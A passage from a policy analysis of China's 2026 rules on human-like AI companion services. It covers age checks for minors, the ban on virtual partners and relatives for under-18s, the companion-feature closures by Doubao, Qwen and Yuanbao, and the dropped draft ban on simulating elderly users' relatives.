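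The CAC could ask providers for the error rates of their systems for detecting minors. Article 22 of the draft required a provider's safety assessment to cover its users' ages and its compliance with Article 12, among other things. Article 23 of the final Measures likewise covers users' age structure and the protection of minors. Neither article mentions error rates, so a provider could describe its detection system without reporting how many minors it misses.

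### What companion apps have done since July 2026

On 14 July 2026, the day before the final Measures took effect, most companion apps still did little to find out who was a minor. Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (2026) tested ten and found only two that verified age. Talkmaker required a name and identity number from anyone who claimed to be an adult. Zhumengdao, which the Shanghai regulator had summoned in 2025, required an identity check when the reporter wrote "I'm a 12-year-old student" in a chat. Most of the others needed only a code sent to a phone and did not ask for the user's age, and one, Pengpeng, did not require an account.

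Several apps tightened their checks after the Measures took effect. Sixth Tone reported that a number of chatbots had begun to require identity verification before use. Beijing Daily's test found that EVE had restricted its service to adults and was checking identities at login. MoMood asked users who claimed to be adults for a name, an identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Zhumengdao, Maoxiang and Xingye still admitted new users without an immediate identity check, although some minors said that an update had required them to verify their identity.

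ByteDance's Maoxiang tried to infer age from conversation. One user received a warning about minors after mentioning growing taller and being 170 cm "this year", and the reporter got the same warning by claiming to be 13. Both could close the warning and carry on. The app had evidently recognised a possible minor, so the draft would have required it to switch the user to minor mode. Under the final Measures, the company might argue that a remark in a chat does not yet identify the user as a minor, but that argument is weak when the user has just claimed to be 13.

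A month after the Measures took effect, 羊城派 tested eight apps. Two required a name and identity number but no face check. The other six displayed a prompt about minor mode that a user could dismiss with one tap. The three newspapers' tests show that many providers were still relying on children to identify themselves. They don't show a trend, because each newspaper tested a different set of apps.

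Real-name registration achieves little without a face check, as the case of a pupil whom 羊城派 calls Zhou Qi shows. She is in her last year of junior secondary school and has four accounts on one companion app, three of them registered as an adult. When the app began to require real names, she used the identity numbers of her father, mother and sister. Her parents don't know. During term she spends two to three hours a day on the app, and she prefers the adult version partly because it has no time limit.

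Zhou's behaviour could still reveal her age, since she presumably mentions school now and then on all four accounts. To act on this, the provider would have to give more weight to her conversations than to a valid identity number. That might be right in her case, but if her sister talked about her student days on her own account, she could have to prove that her identity documents were really hers.

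Two days before the Measures took effect, *南都AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026) reported a notice in which Zhumengdao promised to improve its identity checks and age recognition. EVE asks guardians not to lend children a device on which an adult has already passed the check. This is sound advice, but it relies on parents to deal with a problem that, as Zhou's case suggests, they may not know they have.

### The privacy objection

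A provider can't find the minors among its users without examining the adults too. Identity checks require every adult to hand over a document, while inference involves analysing every user's conversations for signs that the user is a minor. Either way, 920,000 adults in the invented example lose some privacy to protect 80,000 minors.

An identity check also adds a legal name to the intimate conversations that a companion app already holds. Many users want anonymity when they talk to a companion, and those who keep a virtual partner secret worry about being exposed. Online performers who appear as animated characters had a similar worry when YouTube introduced its ID system. They objected that a hacker could use their documents to reveal who they were, according to *Why Vtubers are Scared of YouTube’s New ID System* (2025).

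The argument that Chinese users have little anonymity left to lose understates the risk of a leak. Earlier rules on synthetic media already require providers to verify users' real identities, as Latham & Watkins note, but a phone number can satisfy such a requirement. An app that holds only a phone number does not necessarily know the owner's name or age, and adding a name and identity number makes a leak more damaging.

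A better reply is to ask fewer people for documents. If the app in the example infers age first and asks only flagged adults for proof, at most 46,000 adults would have to identify themselves, one-twentieth of the number under a universal check. But this means software assesses everyone's conversations, so age scores would need the same limits on commercial use as dependence scores.

The draft treats users as adults until something suggests otherwise. In New York, by contrast, a social media company must determine that a user is an adult before it offers algorithmic feeds or night-time notifications, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Summertime Developments in Social Media Laws Protecting Children* (2026). New York's approach should miss fewer minors, but adults must normally prove their age to get the full service. Those who refuse can still use a limited version.

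Providers can also collect less from each person. Under the Cyber Security Association of China's standard, they should not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep inputs that could identify a user. They should also get a guardian's separate consent before using a minor's biometric data to identify the child. An independent service could go further by confirming to the app only that someone is over 18, so the app would never learn the user's name. But the service might learn which companion apps people use, and many would dislike that, especially if the state ran the service.

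These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. How much checking is reasonable depends on what the check protects a child from. Asking for an identity document makes sense before a user enters an erotic role-play, where a 13-year-old who goes undetected could come to real harm. It is much harder to justify for a general chatbot whose user has once complained of feeling lonely, yet the draft applies the same duty to both.

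### No matching duty for elderly users

The draft requires providers to recognise minors but not elderly users, so a provider may not know which users to guide towards naming an emergency contact. It could also unknowingly break the ban on simulating elderly users' relatives.

An identity check would reveal a 70-year-old's age as easily as a 15-year-old's, so the omission matters mainly for apps that infer age or simply ask users whether they are over 18. The final Measures narrow the gap by requiring every user to supply an age but, like the draft, they impose no duty to check whether an older user's answer is true.

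Checks designed to catch minors can also affect elderly users. 404 Media's *Chinese Mobile Game Asks 70 Year Olds to Use Facial Recognition* reports that the Chinese game *Eggy Party* made players over 70 scan their faces because children were using older people's identities to avoid the limits on play. The game's operator then had to explain that this was not discrimination. If a 12-year-old registers for a companion app with a grandmother's identity number, the provider will see an elderly user and may offer the child advice on avoiding scams instead of minor mode.

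## Virtual partners and relatives for minors, and how companies responded

The draft did not forbid any type of AI relationship for minors. A 12-year-old could have had an AI boyfriend if a guardian explicitly consented under Article 12 and the service avoided obscene content and the other material that Article 7 prohibits. Article 14 of the final Measures bans providers from offering anyone under 18 a "virtual intimate relationship" (City-Yuwa's translation), such as a virtual relative or partner, even if a guardian consents.

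The final Measures reversed the draft's treatment of children and elderly users. Under the draft, a provider could have simulated a girl's dead mother for her if her father consented, but could not have offered the same simulation to her elderly maternal grandmother. The final Measures forbid the simulation for the girl but no longer forbid it for her grandmother.

The five departments did not reject all AI companions for children. Article 6 of the final Measures encourages providers to expand into care for children, which Article 6 of the draft did not mention. A company that does so needs to know when a caring AI character counts as a virtual relative.

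### What counts as a virtual intimate relationship

The final Measures give relatives and partners as examples but do not define the term. The definition can't depend on a child's feelings, because a child can love any character and a provider can't know this in advance. A character's name is also a poor guide, since a company can easily change it. It would be more workable to read the term as covering AI that acts as a family member or partner in a continuing emotional exchange.

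A fictional boyfriend is the clearest example of what Article 14 bans. The ban applies whether or not the conversation is sexual, so even a chaste boyfriend modelled on a television character is unlawful for a 17-year-old. Asking a chatbot to write one scene of a love story is different, because the teenager is not in a relationship with the character and one scene is hardly sustained interaction.

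A homework helper called "big sister" is harder to classify. Chinese children often call an unrelated older girl "big sister", so the name alone should not make the helper a virtual relative. If it only explains algebra, Article 2 excludes it as an educational service. If it also asks about the child's day every evening, remembers family quarrels and says that sisters tell each other everything, it is acting as a relative, and would still be doing so if it were renamed "Teacher Lin".

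An AI pet is neither a relative nor a partner. If it only purrs and wags its tail, it probably falls outside the Measures, because it doesn't simulate a natural person. A talking AI cat that comforts a child every night is probably a human-like AI service, but still not an intimate relationship in the sense of Article 14. A child under 14 would need a guardian's consent to use it. The same reasoning applies to talking toys. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, gives children's companion toys as a typical example of emotional AI in physical form.

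A simulation of a child's dead mother is a virtual relative, so Article 14 forbids it even if the father and a psychologist both think it would help. The article has no exception for therapy or a short farewell. The father could still play his daughter old recordings of her mother, since a recording does not interact with her. The ban makes more sense for a 6-year-old who may not understand that her mother cannot come back than for a 17-year-old who knows what the simulation is.

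The largest gap is virtual friends, which the final Measures do not list. A 14-year-old can use one without a guardian's consent, so a company could offer a "best friend" that sends goodnight messages and acts jealous. If a virtual partner is defined by how it behaves, this friend would be one, but a regulator would have to examine conversations to prove it.

A week before the final Measures came out, the CAC used the same term in separate draft rules on "digital humans", virtual people with a visible face or body. According to GDN Online, those rules would also bar virtual intimate relationships for under-18s.

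### The case for a ban

A ban protects even children whose guardians would consent without much thought. It is also easier to check, because an inspector can register as a 15-year-old, ask for a virtual boyfriend and see whether the app provides one. Finding out whether a child has become dependent requires much more information about the child's life.

Virtual partners and relatives also warrant separate treatment because people expect loyalty in these relationships. A message such as "don't leave me" has more force from a boyfriend than from a tutor. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, warned that emotional investment in these services can easily lead to dependence. In comments reported by Sixth Tone, she added that it could weaken people's ability to resolve conflicts and form deep relationships. A teenager whose first partner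 never disagrees gets little practice at either. Having to wait until 18 is a small loss, since it lasts only a few years and the product did not exist a decade ago.

Zhang's warning is an expert's judgement, though, and the best experiments on flattery tested adults. The ban is also based on the chatbot's role, while much of the harm may come from its behaviour. A virtual best friend that tells a girl her classmates don't deserve her could isolate her as much as a virtual boyfriend could.

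Other rules would still apply to this virtual friend. Article 8 forbids catering to users so excessively that it damages their real relationships. China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026) also describes a ban on content that could lead minors into unsafe behaviour or extreme emotions. But if regulators can enforce these rules against a virtual friend, they could also enforce them against a virtual boyfriend, and the separate ban on virtual partners and relatives would add less. That ban is most useful if the rules on behaviour are hard to enforce, and in that case virtual friends remain a problem.

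### The case for consent

A consent rule lets parents treat a 17-year-old differently from a 7-year-old and change their minds later, whereas a ban gives families no choice. In their article on the final Measures, the Xiamen University scholars 董 and 汪 argue for considering users' mental state as well as their age. That approach suggests more caution with a distressed 19-year-old and perhaps less with a 17-year-old who is coping well.

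The most serious worry is that teenagers will move to adult accounts. Under the draft, providers would have had to give parents alerts, time limits and spending controls over a permitted AI partner. A teenager who uses a parent's identity number to get the same partner has none of these protections and may also see content meant for adults. One pupil, Zhou Qi, already has three adult accounts on one companion app.

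Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 teenagers would have supervised AI partners under a consent rule, and that under a ban 700 of them would give up AI partners and 300 would move to adult accounts. The ban would reduce total harm only if an unsupervised partner were less than about 3.3 times as harmful as a supervised one. If half of the teenagers moved, the threshold would fall to two times. This assumes that teenagers who give up AI partners lose nothing, and that none of the 1,000 would use an adult account under a consent rule.

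That last assumption is doubtful. Zhou preferred the adult version partly because it had no time limit, so a supervised AI boyfriend might not have drawn her back. A consent rule would also make AI partners an ordinary, lawful product for children, and some children who would never have looked for one would start using them. Better identity checks would reduce evasion under either rule.

Some teenagers may also lose their only confidant. Article 14 still allows a lonely teenager such as Li Yihang to use an AI that listens without playing a partner or relative. That is a reasonable alternative for someone who has not yet started a virtual relationship, but a much weaker one for a girl who has confided in the same virtual boyfriend for two years. The Measures make no exception for existing relationships and do not require the provider to end one gradually, warn her parents or refer her to a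 counsellor.

Xin's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) contrasts the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. In her account, the American laws leave the relationship to the user's choice and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese approach starts from the user's vulnerability. The contrast fits adults better than minors, since California also gives known minors extra protection and the two approaches to minors differ mainly over who should decide for them.

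The ban is easy to defend for young children, because they can't judge the relationship and consent depends entirely on how careful their parents are. The case is much less clear for 16- and 17-year-olds, and depends mostly on how many of them would borrow an adult's account.

### Safety assessments and fines

Under Article 22 of the final Measures, a provider must carry out a safety assessment when it launches a human-like AI service, adds related functions, or reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Article 23 requires the assessment to cover the provider's protections for minors and elderly users. The draft covered these protections less directly, by requiring providers to assess their compliance with Articles 8 to 20.

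The provider does the assessment itself and sends a report to the provincial cyberspace office. Under Article 27, that office reviews the reports on paper each year and checks the facts. It can order a new assessment if a provider has not followed the rules, and inspect the company on site if necessary. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment, and must reject or remove any app that breaks the rules. For a small developer, losing access to an app store could be a more immediate threat than a fine.

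The draft set no fine of its own. The final Measures add two levels of fines:

| | Draft (Article 29) | Final Measures (Article 30) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary violation | Warning, public criticism, order to correct | The same, and possibly a pause in new registrations or other services |
| Refusal to correct, or a serious case | Suspension of the service | Order to stop the service, and possibly a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
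| Danger to life or health, with actual harm | No separate penalty | Fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The penalties in both articles apply only where no law or administrative regulation provides a penalty. In City-Yuwa's translation, regulators may impose the smaller fine but must impose the larger one when its conditions are met. Article 30 does not specify how directly the service must have caused the harm.

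These fines are small for a large company. Latham & Watkins converts 100,000 yuan to about 15,000 US dollars. The 13-year-old in Ningbo spent nearly 30,000 yuan on a romance game, so four customers spending that much would more than cover the fine. An order to stop the service is a much stronger deterrent. Regulators might also use the larger fines in the 2024 Regulations on minors if they could show that a virtual partner induced addiction.

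It is unclear whether regulators have fined any company under Article 30 since July 2026. The best-documented action against a Chinese companion app, the Shanghai summons of Zhumengdao, came a year before the Measures took effect. A newspaper test in August found six possible cases, all apps that let users dismiss the prompt about minor mode with one tap. Article 29 of the final Measures also allows regulators to summon a company's legal representative and demand changes, which they could do without announcing it.

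### The withdrawals by Yuanbao, Doubao and Qwen

Three of China's largest technology companies closed their companion features around the time the Measures took effect. Their general chatbots, Tencent's Yuanbao, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, had let users create "agents", characters with a fixed personality and way of speaking. Some agents played lovers or dead relatives, but others were tutors and work assistants (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*).

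Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, compiled the dates and data arrangements from company notices and press reports:

| Service | Closure | Conversations and settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yuanbao | 30 June | No longer displayed after closure; the company advised users to copy or screenshot them first |
| Doubao | 15 July, announced on 3 July | Users could view and save them until 15 October |
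| Qwen | 10 July for human-like and user-made agents, 15 July for other agent functions; announced on 4 July | Access ended at closure; users could copy or export them first |

Reports differ on some details. Sixth Tone gives 15 July as the closing date for Qwen's companions, and Yuan and colleagues could not establish whether Alibaba closed them in two stages or changed its schedule. Sixth Tone also describes Doubao's three months as a chance to move data to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app. According to Yuan and colleagues, Doubao only recommended Maoxiang for creating new characters and did not promise to transfer old ones. Doubao's notice suggested exporting conversations as text, but one user reported that there was no export option.

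Going by these dates, Doubao's users had 12 days' notice and Qwen's had as few as six. Article 20 of the final Measures requires providers to give notice before ending a service but sets no minimum period. Article 16 requires them to let users copy their chats. Neither article applied when Tencent closed its feature on 30 June, because both took effect on 15 July.

### What the law required and what the companies chose

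Article 14 of the July rule bans virtual partners and relatives only for minors. No article bans them for adults or forbids users to create their own characters. The three companies had to keep minors away from these relationships, but they closed the features to everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, therefore overstates the rule's effect in reporting that it "forced" the companies to withdraw their companions.

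ByteDance closed the feature on Doubao but kept Maoxiang open, which is the best evidence that it had a choice. Xingye and Zhumengdao also stayed open. Maoxiang's minor mode blocked some interactions. Xingye asked for a guardian's details, offered minors fewer characters and shut them out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., although the Measures set no such hours.

The Measures still had a lot to do with the withdrawals. Doubao gave "product function adjustments" as its reason, but it closed the feature on the day the rules took effect, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. A provider that lets users write their own characters has to stop a 15-year-old from typing "you are my husband" into the description. A general chatbot would have to do this across a huge user base, most of whom came for something else. It would also need a safety assessment and probably an ethics review, since 段, 王 and colleagues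 expect human-like AI to fall under China's rules on expert ethics review. Closing the feature was an easy way to avoid most of this work. Moving it to a separate app let a provider keep the business and confine the duties to one product.

The companies may have had other motives. Some users suspected that ByteDance wanted to move them to a product that made more money. Sixth Tone attributes earlier restrictions mainly to sexual content, and the Chinese developer MiniMax pulled its companion app Glow from several app stores for that reason in 2023. Regulators may also have privately pressured the companies. Article 24 requires a provider to restrict or stop a service if it finds a major safety risk, but none of the three companies is known to have cited such a finding.

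Stanciuc also reports that some users suspected the government wanted to raise the birth rate. Article 14 would be poorly suited to that goal, since it lets adults keep their AI partners.

### How users reacted

The losses upset many people. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. The same Associated Press story, which Fortune published as *'I still miss him'* (2026), reports many complaints, based on social media posts and screenshots.

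Yuan and colleagues studied such posts more systematically, collecting public discussions from the Chinese social media platform RedNote (Xiaohongshu) between 10 April and 10 August 2026. Their searches found 4,035 usable posts with images, and a language model selected 1,556 as relevant. The model's judgments matched the labels for 94.5% of 200 posts that two researchers had labelled by hand. The team then chose 120 posts at random from before, during and after the closures, with a mix of lengths and levels of discussion. By the time the team collected the replies, 31 of the posts had disappeared, leaving 89 posts with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, which the researchers read and coded by theme.

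Many users tried to save their companions by copying chat histories and character descriptions to other apps, or by rebuilding the character with a model on their own computer. This often did not bring back the companion they knew. Some said the new version had forgotten their shared past or invented events, and one compared the move to losing a lover a second time. Others thought their companion had returned. A right to copy chats, as in Article 16, therefore lets users keep a record of the relationship but can't guarantee that it will continue.

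Some users blamed the regulators, while others blamed Doubao, saying the apps that had stayed open proved it could have done the same. A few proposed leaving bad reviews for Maoxiang to pressure ByteDance. Maoxiang's users objected that this could endanger their own companions, and some Doubao users called those who moved to Maoxiang traitors.

Some users did not oppose regulation but wanted stronger protection for minors along with free choice for adults, longer notice and complete exports of their data. One would have accepted an identity check or a reasonable fee to keep an existing companion. This suggests the companies could have offered verified adults a way to stay, although a few posts can't show how many would have taken it.

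The study is good evidence of the kinds of loss people described, but not of how common they were. People who post about a lost companion are probably more upset than those who quietly delete the app. The sample also includes few posts from the weeks after the closures, because 14 of the 34 chosen from that period had disappeared. Most importantly for Article 14, the researchers generally could not verify users' ages, so they can't tell how many of the people grieving were minors, or whether teenagers who lost a virtual partner turned to a friend, an adult account or nobody.

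## The ban on simulating an elderly user's relatives

The CAC draft's strictest rule for elderly users, Article 13, paragraph 2, forbids providers from offering "services that simulate an elderly user's relatives or persons in a specific relationship" with the user. The five departments left it out of the final Measures, so it never became binding.

The sentence that sets out the ban has no conditions or exceptions. It doesn't mention voices or faces, so a text-only chatbot that wrote like the user's daughter would violate the ban. The ban applies whether the relative is alive or dead, whether or not the relative and the user consent, and whatever the provider intends. It is therefore much broader than a ban on copying relatives' voices to manipulate the elderly.

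Article 7 of the draft bans manipulation of users of all ages. Providers may not harm users' mental health through emotional manipulation, use misleading information and "emotional traps" to lead them into unreasonable decisions, or offer services that damage social relationships. Article 13 therefore adds to Article 7 only when a simulated relative does none of these things, or when a regulator can't prove that it does.

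The draft does not define "persons in a specific relationship" (特定关系人). Chinese bribery law also uses the phrase, which the top court and the top prosecutor's office defined in 2007 as an official's close relatives, lovers and others who share the official's interests. In the draft, it would presumably include an elderly user's unmarried partner, and perhaps a close friend.

### Five test cases

Article 13 makes no exception for consent. If a man let an app copy his voice and manner so that it could chat with his 72-year-old mother, the draft would forbid the service even if both of them agreed to it. He could send her recordings, and he could probably have software read out messages he had written, even in a copy of his voice. Article 2 covers only services that simulate a person's patterns of thinking as well as a style of communication, and software that only reads his words aloud doesn't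 do that. The ban would apply once the AI composed the replies.

The ban would also prevent a 68-year-old widow from using an AI simulation of her late husband, even if she understands that it is a simulation and her children approve. If the threshold is 60, a widow could start using such a simulation at 59, and the provider would have to withdraw it when she turned 60.

In the third case, a companion app offers "Xiaoyu", a cheerful girl who calls the user Grandma but is not based on a real person. On a narrow reading, Article 13 covers only copies of the user's real relatives, so Xiaoyu is lawful. On a broad reading, it covers any character that acts as a relative. Geopolitechs describes the ban as covering services that "simulate family relationships", which fits the broad reading. The Chinese wording fits the narrow reading better, since it refers to the user's own relatives. The final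 Measures use a different term, "virtual relative", in their ban for minors. The narrow reading is odd, though, because a lonely woman could become as attached to Xiaoyu as to a copy of a real grandchild.

The ban could also affect general chatbots. A 70-year-old woman who has quarrelled with her sister might describe the sister's temper to a chatbot and ask it to play her, so that she can rehearse an apology. It is doubtful whether the draft covers this chatbot, since 贾 and 龙 thought "emotional interaction" needed further clarification. If it does, the company is simulating her sister, even if the rehearsal lasts only ten minutes. A sensible regulator would treat this differently from a product sold as a copy of the sister, but the draft, unlike the final Measures, does not require the interaction to be "sustained". A cautious company might therefore stop its chatbot from playing any user's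 relatives.

Finally, the provider may not know the user's age. Article 13 does not require it to know, so a company could break the ban without realising that its customer was 66. The consequences would be mild at first, because Article 29 starts with warnings and orders to correct. Asking for the age of everyone who wants a simulated relative would help, except when the person who pays for the simulation isn't the one who talks to it. A 45-year-old can order a simulation of her late father for her mother, and the company may have no dealings with the mother before the first call. The draft doesn't define "user", so the company could argue that its user is the daughter.

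### A dead son on a video call

AFP's *Checking risks from AI avatars* (2026) describes a real case close to this last one. A video widely shared in China in April 2026 showed an elderly woman chatting with an avatar of her dead son. After he died in a car accident, her family had approached Super Brain, a company that makes AI avatars of the dead. The avatar copied his speech and movements so closely that she believed he was on a video call. A related hashtag drew more than 90 million views on the social media platform Weibo.

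Super Brain's founder, Zhang Zewei, called it a "well-intentioned lie" and told AFP that the company always obtains consent from the dead person's family. But the mother, who is also family, can't have consented to a copy of a son she believed was alive.

The family may well have wanted to spare her the grief, but the lie also keeps her from mourning her son or visiting his grave, and the family has to keep explaining why he never comes home. She may also lose money. China's Civil Code makes parents first-order heirs, alongside the spouse and children, but a mother who thinks her son is alive won't claim her share of his estate. Nothing suggests that this family wanted to cheat her, but a dishonest one could buy the same service.

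Another Super Brain customer, Zhang Xinyu, 47, from Liaoning province, knew she was talking to an avatar. She was depressed and lonely after her father died of cancer, and two years before the interview she had the company make an avatar of him. She said that talking to it left her feeling recharged and motivated. Some of her friends called this false comfort and feared she would never move on. She replied that the love behind it was real even if the comfort was simulated.

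Her account shows that an informed adult can find such a copy comforting, but not whether she would have recovered as well without it. People who regret buying an avatar may also be less willing to talk to a reporter. She was also too young for Article 13 to apply to her.

Research adds little about elderly users. In *The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection*, Huang Jinquan lists the needs that AI copies of the dead meet, including emotional connection, keeping memories and passing on wisdom. He warns of emotional dependence, confusion about identity and damage to human dignity, and wants users to avoid becoming too absorbed. His analysis is philosophical and doesn't measure how many mourners are comforted and how many become dependent. The trials of robots and chatbots for loneliness don't measure this either, because they did not test copies of people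 the participants had lost.

The Han Kun lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues think a lifelike face and voice can make users feel they are dealing with a particular person, such as a dead relative, which increases the risk of confusion and dependence. Yet they also argue that users often invest more feeling in plain text or voice, because these leave more to the imagination. If they are right, the draft was sensible to cover text as well as lifelike avatars, but no trial has tested this judgement either.

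### Whether elderly users needed a ban

The draft gives no reason for the ban. To justify it, the CAC would have had to show that elderly users are misled by AI relatives, or grow attached to them, more easily than other adults, that they lose money or contact with real people as a result, and that warnings and consent can't prevent the harm.

Some elderly people may be easier to mislead, since cognitive decline becomes more common with age. But age may not have been the main reason the woman on the video call believed what she saw, because her own family was deceiving her with a very good copy. A 40-year-old might have believed a similar call that seemed to come from a brother. Attachment is a separate problem, because a widow who orders a copy of her husband isn't misled.

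A difference in risk between age groups would not by itself justify a ban for everyone in one of them. Suppose simulated relatives would seriously harm 10% of users over 60 and 5% of younger adults (both figures are invented). A ban for users over 60 would deny the service to nine people for each one it protected, and it would not protect the younger adults who were harmed.

Simulating a relative can reduce real contact, most clearly when the relative is alive. If a copy of the son chats with his mother every evening, he may feel less need to phone her himself. An invented companion is less likely to have this effect, because its calls don't feel like his. But a mother with dementia may ask for her son twenty times a day, and a son with a job can't answer every time. A copy might calm her between his real calls.

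A simulation of a dead husband can't reduce a widow's contact with him, but it might lead her to see less of her living friends. She would also depend on a company to keep the simulation available. When Doubao and other chatbots closed their companion features in 2026, one user compared moving a companion to another app to losing a lover a second time, which would be nearly literal for a widow.

Money is a more direct worry, since a widow might find it hard to refuse a paid upgrade suggested in her husband's voice. Criminals can also use cloned voices to demand money, but they would ignore a ban on providers. Article 7 already forbids legitimate companies from using emotional traps that lead to unreasonable decisions, so Article 13 would mainly have spared the regulator having to prove there was a trap.

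Warnings work against deception but do much less against attachment. The woman on the video call probably would not have been deceived if she had seen and understood a clear notice that her son was AI-generated. The widow, however, already knows that her husband is dead. Consent has limits too. In the week after a funeral, a person may agree to a simulation they would otherwise refuse, and someone with dementia may agree in the morning and believe by the afternoon that the voice is real.

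These are good reasons to regulate consent more carefully, but they don't show that consent is worthless. The CAC could have required a waiting period after a death, banned simulated relatives from selling anything, and added special checks for users with dementia. A competent 68-year-old can marry, sell her flat or make a will without anyone's permission. There should be a strong reason to stop her from talking to a simulation of her husband, and the available evidence doesn't provide one. The case is much stronger for banning simulations that an elderly person mistakes for the real relative.

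The ban is compatible with Article 6 of the draft, which encourages companionship for the elderly. A company could still have offered a chess partner or a patient listener, but it would have had to keep that companion from taking on the role of a son or daughter, even though that may be the role a lonely parent wants it to play.

### Age as a measure of vulnerability

The Xiamen University scholars 董 and 汪 object to the final Measures' use of age alone to decide who needs protection. They point out that under the Civil Code, legal capacity depends on mental condition as well as age. Their objection applies equally to Article 13 of the draft.

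A lawsuit in California concerns a 56-year-old man with a long history of alcohol abuse, self-harm and mental illness. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions and contributed to a murder-suicide in which he and his mother died. At 56, he would have counted as an ordinary adult under both Chinese texts.

董 and 汪 would extend special protection to people with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems. Before a user opened a highly immersive feature, the provider would assess the risk with questionnaires and signs in the user's behaviour, much as a financial firm checks whether an investment suits a client. It could then:

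- restrict or close immersive features for high-risk users who have nobody to look after them;
- set time limits or stronger reminders for users at some risk who can still judge for themselves;
- apply only the ordinary safeguards to everyone else.

The proposal is inconsistent about the contact person's role. Its suggested article would require the contact's consent before a provider offered companionship to a user with a mental health problem, which would let the contact block access. Yet under the proposal, the contact is also meant to help with decisions and not restrict access.

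Assessing users of simulated relatives would at least let a company distinguish a healthy widow from a man with advanced dementia, which Article 13 does not do. But the company would have to judge the mental state of customers who have just lost someone, and ordinary grief can look a lot like depression. Age is a crude criterion, but a company can check it without making that judgment.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

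| | Draft, Article 13 | EU AI Act, Article 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is protected | Elderly users | People vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation |
| What the provider must have done | Simulated a relative or similar person | Exploited the vulnerability and materially distorted behaviour, or aimed to |
| Harm | Not required | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

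Under the EU rule, the consenting son's copy would normally be lawful, but it would probably become unlawful if the company used it to talk his confused mother into spending her savings. The EU rule is closer to the manipulation rules in Article 7 of the draft than to Article 13. It allows the widow's harmless use and can protect a disabled 40-year-old, but a regulator has to prove much more than under Article 13, which would have required only the user's age and the identity of the person simulated.

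Vietnam's AI law also bans exploiting vulnerable groups, which according to 董 and 汪 include children, the elderly, disabled people, ethnic minorities and people without legal capacity. EU policy on AI companions may become stricter, since 段, 王 and colleagues report that some members of the European Parliament want to class them as "high-risk".

### What the final Measures require instead

Article 15 of the final Measures replaces the ban with four duties. In City-Yuwa's translation, a provider that serves elderly people must:

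- give them more guidance on healthy use of the service;
- warn them of safety risks in a conspicuous way;
- respond promptly when they ask questions or request help with the service;
- safeguard their legal rights and interests.

None of these duties stops a company from simulating a relative. They are also vague, since a help page in large type might count as guidance and the article does not specify which risks a provider must mention. For a simulated husband, "this voice will never need your money" would be a far more useful warning than general advice to use AI sensibly. More detail may follow, as Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute called for supporting standards in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), a report published on the day the Measures took effect.

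Other articles still limit what a simulated relative may do. Article 8 forbids providers from using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Article 18 requires providers to make users aware that they are dealing with an AI. The call from the dead son took place before the Measures came into force, but a provider that ran such a call today would break Article 18 if it left the mother believing that her son was speaking, even if the rest of the family had agreed.

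| Simulation | Draft | Final Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Living son, with his consent | Banned | Allowed, if his mother knows it is an AI |
| Dead husband, at his widow's request | Banned | Allowed on the same condition |
| Dead son, when his mother thinks he is alive | Banned | Unlawful because of the deception |
| Invented granddaughter | Unclear | Allowed, if the user knows it is an AI |
| Ordinary chatbot playing a sister for ten minutes | Banned if the draft covers the chatbot | Probably outside the Measures |

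The CAC does not appear to have published a reason for dropping the ban. Xin, who compared the draft with American laws, notes the deletion in a footnote without explaining it. A CAC official quoted by Legal Affairs Reference described the aims of the Measures only in general terms, as sound development and regulated use.

The government may have dropped the ban because it wants more AI products for the elderly. Article 6 of the final Measures still encourages companionship for them, and no longer requires providers to demonstrate safety and reliability before expanding into it. The ban was also hard to apply, because providers had no duty to find out who was elderly. The five departments introduced a ban on virtual relatives for minors, so they did not object to such bans in principle. They may have decided that elderly adults can choose for themselves.

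Another possible explanation is that the CAC preferred to deal with simulations of relatives in its separate draft rules on the use of real people's faces and voices, which it published a week before the final Measures.

### The draft rules on digital virtual humans

The CAC released the Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services for comment on 3 April 2026. In the translation given in *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (Xiangxiang Ma, 2026), a digital virtual human is a virtual figure that simulates human appearance and has features such as a voice, behaviour, the ability to interact or a personality. A computer or a real person can control it. An employee who spoke to the mother using a simulation of her dead son's face would therefore be operating a digital virtual human. The call might still fall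 outside the rules on human-like AI, because a person rather than a machine would be deciding what to say.

A copy of a dead husband that exists only as a voice on the phone would probably fall outside the definition of a digital human because it doesn't simulate his appearance. The final Measures would still cover it if the conversations were sustained and emotional.

段, 王 and colleagues note that the final Measures govern how an AI behaves towards its user, while the digital human rules govern whose identity it assumes. The digital human rules therefore mainly protect the person copied, whereas Article 13 of the earlier draft protected the elderly person who talks to the copy.

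Consent is the main protection for a living person. Huang Chunlin, in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, explains that Article 7 requires a person's separate consent before anyone uses their sensitive personal information, such as facial features or voice data, to build a digital human. If the person withdraws consent, the digital human must be removed, according to 段, 王 and colleagues. The son in Shenzhen could agree to a video avatar for his mother and end it whenever he liked. That is fair to him, but his mother could suddenly lose her evening companion if they quarrelled.

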